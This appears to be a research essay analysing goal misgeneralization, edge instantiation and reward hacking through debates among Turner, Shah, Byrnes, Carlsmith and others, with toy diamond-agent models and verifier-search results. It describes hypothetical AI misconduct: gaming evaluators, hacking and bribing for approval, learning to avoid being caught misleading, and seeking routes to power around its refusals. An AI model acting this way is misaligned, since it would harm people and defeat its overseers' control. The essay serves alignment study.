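Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "error". An agent can be wrong by its own standard, as when it expects a plan to yield diamonds and gets none. It can also want something its designers didn't intend, in which case its plan may work as it hoped.

One of Turner's correspondents described a mistake that an agent could recognize as one. A boy who wants to work hard reads some popular neuroscience, then asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. He overrates the plan because he is wrong about surgery. Turner agreed that the kind of agent he favours could make a similar mistake, though it wouldn't be looking for such mistakes. More knowledge would prevent this kind of mistake, but the diamond agent could know everything about glass, including that its trainers don't want any, and still prefer the glass plan.

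Self-knowledge can make the designers' problem worse. In the earlier model, one plan in a million outscores all the ordinary ones but is worth nothing. Planners did well when they searched 100,000 candidates and terribly when they searched 10 million. An agent that knows this and agrees that the overvalued plans are worthless will stop at around 100,000, but an agent that prefers those plans will search all 10 million because it expects to find some of them.

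Vivek Hebbar proposed that an agent could doubt its own scores if it were loyal to an ideal standard that its internal evaluator only approximates. The evaluator could then give a low score to a wide search for its own highest-scoring plan, because that search would find one of its mistakes. Turner doubted that people work like this. He thinks a person's dispositions rest on more dispositions, or shards "all the way down", rather than on an ideal standard. His account is simpler, but it leaves the diamond agent with no standard by which valuing glass is a mistake.

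In an exchange Turner quotes, the other person suggests that an agent's values can't be wrong from its own point of view, but that from the human's point of view the agent is searching for gaps between its values and the human's. Turner replied that this needed more argument and that, even if true, it wouldn't be the optimizer's curse. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, he argued, the child isn't searching for ways to differ from him. But he accepted that an AI that wanted paperclips would systematically choose plans that are bad for people.

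Byrnes thinks the problem is the same whether the designers rely on a grader or on the agent's own values. If the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, a plan can be a brilliant way to make diamonds by the agent's standard but an exploit by the programmer's. This conflict remains even if a description of the agent leaves out the programmer. Byrnes seems right if the goal is to get diamonds.

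An agent could recognize a built-in error in its values if it cared about getting the concept right. The optimist in the liemond debate suggested that an agent might treat "diamond" as a pointer to something in the world, and use books, the web and people to find out what that is. Learning that jewellers reject glass would then count against the glass plan. But training would have to produce an agent that cares about such evidence, rather than one that simply likes shiny things.

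Nate Soares doubted that training a robot around diamonds would give it a simple desire for diamonds. He expected a mixture of attractions to glittering things, to stones cut in a certain style and to being near diamonds. The values the agent kept after reflection would depend heavily on how it resolved the conflicts among these attractions, and the result it liked best would probably not be diamonds.

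A commenter on Turner's essay argued that reflection brings back the problem. Suppose the hard-working boy moves to a tropical island and has to teach himself from recorded lectures. His old habits lose their triggers, so he has to notice that he values hard work and plan for it explicitly. The commenter thought a capable agent would do this with all its values and eventually combine them into one goal to maximize. A kind person who did so might turn a reluctance to kill and a wish to cheer people up into a utilitarianism that overrides both. Another commenter replied that the boy's existing dispositions still determine which goals he adopts. Few people, even philosophically minded ones, give up their childhood scruples for a theory.

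Turner imagines Soares making a related objection, that an AI that gets smarter is in effect considering more options, which should bring back the curse. He answers that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, and will avoid doing so if it can foresee the problem. This is a good answer for mistakes the agent could recognize, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid liemonds.

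### People as evidence

Turner uses the example of people, who plan well despite having imperfect values. He says he usually considers at most three plans at a sitting, and that most of the work of planning happens in the habits of thought that suggest them. On this view, a person's values contain many exploitable errors, but these seldom matter because the person seldom thinks of plans that would exploit them.

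Wei Dai objected that people often fall for scams, join cults or invent crazy ideologies, even though they already think the way Turner describes. Turner answered that most of these cases involve other people optimizing ideas to win support, so the adversary isn't the victim's own planner. Dai thought many strange religions and philosophies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves, though others, perhaps including Scientology, were deliberate attempts to influence people. Turner then raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but didn't think this affected his main point, which was about agents that search through every plan or aim at a grader's output. He added that the major religions have presumably gone through a kind of selection, in which more persuasive ideas spread without anyone designing them.

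One of Turner's examples supports Dai's case. A person's taste for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people. This argument is tailored to their altruism, which then also motivates the purchase. This is ordinary motivated reasoning and requires no outside adversary. Turner expects it to disappear in agents smart enough to make their values cooperate, but this is a guess.

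Dai replied that even a limited search can be dangerous, because an AI as capable as human society might have to do as much searching as that society does. Suppose one in a million unusual lines of thought is dangerous, and a person follows 1,000 of them in a lifetime. About one person in 1,000 would follow a dangerous one. An agent that did the thinking of a million such people would follow about 1,000, and it would have to catch every case itself, without the other people who can restrain an unlucky individual.

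Contraception is a better test case than cults for errors built into what an agent wants. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, partly by giving them a desire for sex. People who understand this still use contraception and don't feel that they are fooling themselves, so they are in the same position as the diamond agent with respect to glass.

Carlsmith notes that natural selection couldn't make people care about reproductive fitness itself, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. A model can understand a concept without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks this early understanding makes it more likely that human concepts will shape what a model wants.

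### Refusing kinds of action

In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith accepts that flawed long-term goals fail under extreme optimization, so he would base safety on motives to refuse certain kinds of action. For example, an AI with a motive not to lie would refuse any action that involves lying. It would refuse to lie today even if this led it to tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells.

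Carlsmith thinks such motives tolerate more error because they don't require as accurate a concept. Telling whether an unfamiliar photograph shows a cat takes a fairly good concept of "cat", but producing the most cat-like image possible without going wrong takes a much better one. Refusing dishonest actions is more like judging whether a photograph shows a cat. An honest person makes sure that an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, without searching for the most honest action possible.

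In one thought experiment, an AI cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. People's concepts of honesty also differ slightly. If Sally would be honest in some strange situation, the small difference between her concept and Bob's is only a weak reason to expect him to lie there. Even an AI that looked for the most "schmonest" action would probably do something odd rather than take over the world. An agent that maximizes a long-term result has a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any such result, but an agent that chooses actions for properties of the actions themselves usually has no such reason.

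Carlsmith concedes that this reassurance weakens if the refusals have to hold back a strong long-term goal. An AI that wants to take power and won't lie may find a way to do it that involves no lying, at least as it understands the word. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. The AI is then searching for ways around its own concept of lying, as a planner would with any other filter. Suppose an AI's refusals have an independent 99 per cent chance of blocking each route to power. The chance that at least one route stays open is about 10 per cent with ten routes and over 99.99 per cent with 1,000.

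More human-like concepts wouldn't solve this. Carlsmith points out that even an AI that shared human moral ideals exactly could look for a suitably virtuous way to take control. He therefore wants people to limit the AI's routes to control as well as its motives. He would also prefer an AI to pursue long-term results only because it was instructed to. If its motive to follow instructions failed in an unfamiliar situation, it might also stop pursuing those results, which would make it less useful but also less dangerous.

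The refusals also need the right weight. If they have too little, the AI will lie when it has enough to gain. If they are absolute, it may focus entirely on the tiny chance that something it does will count as a lie, and become useless for anything else. An AI that won't lie might also build another AI that will, unless its refusals cover that too.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more thorough kind of corrigibility in mind than Carlsmith does. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which sets out their side, describes a 2014 proposal to make AIs "corrigible", meaning that they would reliably want to cooperate with their programmers even though their values weren't yet right. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that an AI corrigible in this original sense wouldn't have the problem of unblocked routes at all, while Carlsmith's version sets a goal against a list of refusals. The reader also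 doubted that refusals would be deeply held by an AI that developers train mainly to get results, whereas people keep to norms partly because they want to think well of themselves.

No one knows how much error these refusals can tolerate. Carlsmith has seen arguments that a slightly wrong long-term goal ends in disaster, but no similar arguments about refusals that looked perfect in training and are slightly wrong. He is somewhat reassured that current AIs' good behaviour carries over fairly well to unfamiliar situations, though few of those situations have offered an AI a realistic way to take power. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives turning down such an opportunity.

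## Whether goal misgeneralization and edge instantiation are one failure

People usually think of goal misgeneralization as an agent valuing the wrong thing. They think of edge instantiation in a learned value as an agent valuing nearly the right thing but rating a few strange plans far too highly. If these are the same failure, a developer who learns to prevent one has probably learned to prevent the other. Otherwise, an agent could pass every test for one and still have the other.

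### The case for one failure

Goal misgeneralization and edge instantiation can be described as one failure. Training leaves the agent with a learned value that is accurate on inputs like its training data but badly wrong on some others, and the agent acts on the error. On this view, the two differ only in where the unfamiliar input comes from. In CoinRun, the researchers supplied it by moving the coin, while in the glass example the diamond agent's own planner supplied it.

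*From Approximation to Emergence* gives a similar account of reward hacking in chatbots, where a model gets a high score without doing what its designers intended. The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers from one distribution, but optimization leads the chatbot to write answers from another, which those comparisons don't cover. Reward hacking is therefore a kind of distribution shift, which is also the usual term for what happened when the coin moved.

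The earlier model of rare overvalued plans makes the view more precise. If a small fraction *q* of the available plans are overvalued and the planner considers *n* plans at random, the chance that at least one of them is overvalued is about 1 − e^(−*nq*), so only the product *nq* matters. A new environment that makes such plans 1,000 times more common is as risky as a search 1,000 times larger in the old environment. A system that doesn't search has *n* = 1, so it fails often only if the environment makes *q* large.

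The agent can also change its own environment without meaning to. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were valuable. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Another agent, which never stopped learning, became so good at chopping down trees that it cleared most of its forests before it learned to let them regrow.

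Shah and colleagues also imagine a programming AI that has come to value people clicking "merge" on its code. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Once the AI knows more about the world, it finds that it can get more clicks by hacking to steal billions of dollars and using the money to bribe people. Its goal was wrong all along, but the serious harm begins only when its search reaches an extreme plan, much as with Yudkowsky's smile agent.

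*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a point close to the argument that a better planner can be worse. It concerns agents that plan with a learned model of reward. Better predictions would normally make such an agent more reliable in new situations, but if its reward model is biased, they could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

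Researchers don't strictly separate the labels. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for a broader family that includes goal misgeneralization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) links reward hacking to goal misgeneralization through models that do well on the available signals while drifting from what their designers care about. But this overlap in terminology is only weak evidence that the failures have the same cause.

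### The case for two

A system can misgeneralize without searching at all. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021), a later version of the CoinRun paper, describes agents that choose actions directly from the screen, with no planner and therefore no search budget. One agent was trained on a game in which keys open chests and only chests earn reward, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers switched to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

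Goal misgeneralization does not require a faulty value function. The CoinRun policy and its critic learned different substitutes for the coin, and Langosco and colleagues note that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values. A defender of the single-failure view could reply that the policy's behaviour implies values of its own, but then "the learned value is wrong" means little more than that the system does the wrong thing in new situations, which is true of many failures in machine learning.

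Edge instantiation can happen without any learning, as with a smile agent whose programmers wrote its objective by hand. Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), challenges readers to write code for a reward function that would make an AI support human well-being, and offers to explain how an AI could game whatever they write. A hand-written formula has no training data, so the failure can't come from new inputs differing from that data.

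Langosco and colleagues distinguish the cases by how well the agent scores on its training reward. An agent misbehaves but still scores highly if its designers specified the wrong reward, whereas it scores poorly if its goal has misgeneralized. By this standard, edge instantiation covers two kinds of failure. The smile agent gets an excellent score from its formula, so the formula is at fault. The diamond agent's trainers rewarded only diamonds, so cutting glass would earn it no reward, and its failure is also goal misgeneralization. The single-failure view is therefore plausible only for learned values.

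The distinction can be hard to apply. OpenAI's language model InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization, because the model had probably seen few harmful questions in training. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the problem was the training signal. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed among themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both failures can occur together if designers specify a goal imperfectly and the AI then generalizes badly from it.

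The two failures also tend to involve different kinds of input. In a study of goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. A yellow gem is an ordinary input, and any test that included one would have exposed the ambiguity. In edge instantiation, a value function that is nearly right may fail only on extreme plans that nobody would think to include in a test.

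### Three diamond agents

Suppose three agents dig for diamonds in a quarry where every shiny stone is a diamond. Each plan for a day's digging yields between 0 and 10 grams of stones, with every amount equally likely. The first agent learned to value shiny stones. The second learned to value diamonds, but it mistakenly gives one plan in a million a score of 20 when that plan yields nothing. The third values shiny stones and makes the same rare error.

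Their owners then move them to a quarry where one plan in ten yields diamonds and the rest yield quartz, which is just as shiny. The table gives the average grams of diamond per day, with a faultless agent for comparison.

| Agent | Old quarry, 100 plans | New quarry, 100 plans | Old quarry, 10 million plans | New quarry, 10 million plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 9.9 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
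| Values shiny stones | 9.9 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Values diamonds, with rare gaps | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both faults | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four agents look the same in the old quarry with a small search. Moving to the new quarry ruins the first agent's results, but it affects the second only because diamonds are scarcer there, which affects the faultless agent equally. A larger search ruins the second agent's results and slightly improves the first's. The third agent fails under either change, and once its search is large, nobody could tell from its output that it also values quartz.

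This clean split depends on which plans are available. Suppose the first agent has a furnace in the old quarry, and one plan in 10,000 makes 50 grams of glass. With 100 plans to choose from, it makes glass about one day in 100. With 10 million, it makes glass every day, although the quarry hasn't changed. This was the pessimist's concern in the liemond debate. The second agent can also fail without a larger search. Suppose its false scores come from wet gravel in a certain light, and the new quarry is so rainy that one plan in 50 involves such gravel. With only 100 plans to choose from, it chooses such a plan on 87 per cent of days.

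Either fault can therefore show up in either way, depending on how common the overvalued plans are. That supports the single-failure view of how the agents go wrong. But reducing search affects the two faults differently. Cutting the second agent's search back to 100 plans makes it safe again in the old quarry, while cutting the first agent's search in the new quarry makes it do worse. The first agent would average half a gram if it took the first plan it considered.

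### Varying the environment and the search separately

The example suggests an experiment in which researchers train many planning agents, freeze their values, and measure how each performs under two conditions, a changed environment with the same search budget and a larger budget in the same environment. The available actions would have to stay the same throughout, because the effect of a new option, such as a new furnace, could be mistaken for an effect of search. Researchers would also need to record the learned score and the true value of every chosen plan. If the score rises while the value falls, and the agent predicted the outcome correctly, its values are at fault. If there is only one failure, agents that do badly in one condition should tend to do badly in the other, and a remedy for the problem in one condition should help in both.

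*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) provides a way to control the change of environment. A level is "distinguishing" if the true goal and a substitute goal favor different behavior there. A fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are distinguishing. The risk of goal misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. An experimenter could keep α at 0 and raise both β and the search budget in steps.

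No published study seems to have done this with an agent's goals. The CoinRun experiments changed only the environment. Hamrick and colleagues raised MuZero's search budget in unfamiliar mazes, but their agents just played badly. The closest experiments concern language models that solve problems with a verifier, a separate network that steers the search by scoring each partial solution.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared verifier-guided search with sampling many solutions. They counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was right. In some runs, they left the tested level of difficulty out of training. The table shows how far search was ahead of or behind sampling when the verifier predicted whether a partial solution would end in the right answer.

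| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, included in training | +17.7% | −19.3% |
| Level 4, left out | +14.1% | −25.8% |
| Level 5, included in training | +7.0% | −23.9% |
| Level 5, left out | +1.2% | −32.8% |

Leaving out Level 4 lowered the search's result by 3.6 points with one solution and 6.5 with 32. Leaving out Level 5 lowered it by 5.8 and 8.9 points. Both drops were about 3 points larger with the larger budget, as one would expect if unfamiliarity and search do harm through the same errors. However, Yu and colleagues also tried a verifier that judges whether each step is correct, and its results don't show a consistent pattern. With that verifier, leaving out Level 4 lowered the result by 5.4 points with one solution and only 2.3 with 32. The negative figures mean only that search improved more slowly than sampling did, not that more search solved fewer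 problems.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast, using a verifier trained on problems from the same source as MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark. Beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step, stayed competitive on MATH as the budget increased. On science questions, which were unfamiliar to the verifier, beam search with step-by-step scores got worse once it kept three or more solutions and tried the same number of continuations of each. With five of each, it raised accuracy on MATH from 70.6 per cent for a single attempt to 77.4, but lowered it on the science questions from 56.0 to 44.8. The science questions are also multiple choice, unlike those in MATH, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

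A formula in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) may explain the contrast. In this formula, the maximum width at which beam search still helps grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is how much better correct paths are than incorrect ones and σ is the noise in the scores. Ignoring constants, a ratio of 3 allows a width of about 8,000, and a ratio of 1.5 allows about 9. An unfamiliar environment that doubled the noise could therefore make a previously safe search harmful.

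These results suggest that a change of environment and a larger search can worsen each other's effects. But the results concern verifiers that misjudge mathematics and science, and a system that gives wrong answers isn't necessarily pursuing a different goal.

### Shah and Turner on values and evaluations

Rohin Shah and Alex Turner argued about a related question in the comments on one of Turner's 2022 essays. Turner had contrasted an agent that values diamonds with one that seeks high marks from an evaluator of diamond-making plans. Shah replied that both designs have the same problem, because information about what is good has to get from people into whatever selects the agent's plans. If that information is slightly distorted, strong selection will favour plans that people wouldn't want.

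Turner imagined a mother who makes her son value hard work. Shah asked why she wouldn't instead end up with a son who values difficult challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, trainers who mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones might reward the plan that produced them, and so teach the agent to value pictures. Or they might reinforce the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and the agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

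Turner answered that seeking high marks adds a second problem. An agent successfully trained to value diamonds makes diamonds, but one successfully trained to seek high marks will still look for ways to fool the evaluator, so the evaluator must also withstand everything the agent can think of. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train an evaluator secure against a planner of similar intelligence. He thought values could be less exact. For example, he expected two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, to both make diamonds even if they became superintelligent.

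Shah thought this comparison was unfair because it assumed that trainers had instilled the right values but not that they had built a good enough evaluator. He thought both problems came from the difficulty of judging an agent's plans accurately. In what he called a loose argument, he reasoned that trainers who misjudge plans will reinforce the wrong values, so they must judge plans accurately to instill the right ones. If they can do that, they already have a reliable evaluator. He allowed that instilling values might need only an 80 per cent solution, while an evaluator under attack might need 99 per cent.

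During training, people judge the plans that the agent produces. An evaluator that a planner optimizes against must also be right about plans nobody has seen, and accurate judgment in training doesn't guarantee that. It doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right values either, since the CoinRun agent received correct rewards and still learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

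Shah claimed only that it was unclear which design was better, not that the designs were identical. Another participant, who defended Turner's preferred design, agreed that the answer wasn't obvious. Turner seems right that seeking high marks is an extra problem, but that doesn't settle how many kinds of failure there are among agents that don't seek them. The agents in the quarries never think about their own scores, yet between them they have both faults.

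### Updating desires too much or too little

Byrnes connects the two failures through the choice of how long an agent keeps revising what it wants. He considers a future AI that learns roughly as he thinks brains do, through two processes. One builds knowledge of the world and finds plans, and the other adjusts desires to match a reward signal. A person uses only the first when they hear that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, but also uses the second when they try a new activity, enjoy it and want to do it again.

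The longer the second process runs, the more closely the agent's desires match the reward, including its flaws. If the reward depends on human feedback, the agent may come to want positive feedback by any means, including kidnapping people's families. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting and equates it with specification gaming, the exploitation of a flawed objective. Developers could stop the updates early, but the agent would keep the desires it had at that point, which may generalize badly to new situations. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting and equates it with goal misgeneralization.

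Suppose the diamond agent gets its reward from a sensor at the quarry gate. It might want shiny stones early in training, diamonds later, and a high sensor reading in the end. Its developers would like to stop training while it wants diamonds, but it may never go through that stage. Byrnes thinks an AI would probably learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them. So he doesn't regard the problem as ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns the true pattern before the noise, and he doesn't expect stopping all updates at a set time to work.

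He has more hope for blocking only some updates. People do this when they avoid cigarettes so that they won't start wanting them. He also suggests that people learn compassion from those around them, but don't unlearn it when they think about someone who isn't there. Similarly, developers might find the concept of "human flourishing" inside an AI, make it a very strong desire and prevent later updates from weakening it.

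One drawback of stopping early is that the result depends on accidents of training, such as which desires came first. Byrnes is more worried that concepts change as an agent learns. For example, helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist to lose their faith fits some associations of "being helpful" and conflicts with others, and new technology could create far stranger cases. A person would consult their own moral feelings, but an AI without those feelings might decide almost at random.

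One reader objected that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral situations. Byrnes anticipates this objection in his essay and argues that these situations are less new to a language model than they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Another reader noted that "over" and "under" suggest a safe middle, but an agent could have both problems at once, as the third diamond agent does.

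### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

Byrnes sums up the choice as "pick your poison". Even if more updating prevents one failure and causes the other, that is only weak evidence that they are different failures. Drivers who drift left and drivers who drift right need opposite corrections, but both have failed to stay in their lane.

The conflict Byrnes describes also arises only because the reward is flawed. CoinRun's reward was correct, and training on some levels with randomly placed coins made the failure rarer. Updating would also help the diamond agent with rare gaps, as long as its trainers could find an overvalued plan and reward it correctly. So Byrnes's trade-off distinguishes goal misgeneralization from exploiting a bad reward, but not from edge instantiation in a learned value.

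The two failures do differ in how hard their errors are to find. Trainers would see that the first agent likes quartz after a single day in the new quarry. They would have to check about 3 million random plans to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one of the second agent's gaps. More varied training, which Shah and colleagues recommend for reducing goal misgeneralization, is therefore much better suited to the first fault, and searching for the agent's worst errors is better suited to the second.

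Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping many value functions that fit the training data and asking people to decide whenever the functions disagree. Like taking the lowest of several scores, this helps only with errors that the functions don't all share. Those probably include most rare gaps, but perhaps not the taste for quartz. If the functions disagreed often, the agent would also have to stop and ask too often to be useful.

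A developer who treats the two faults as one could easily fix one and stop. Training the third agent in the new quarry might stop it from valuing quartz, and its daily yield with 100 plans would rise from 1 gram to 9. But it would then be the same as the second agent, and would still end up with no diamonds when it searched through 10 million plans.
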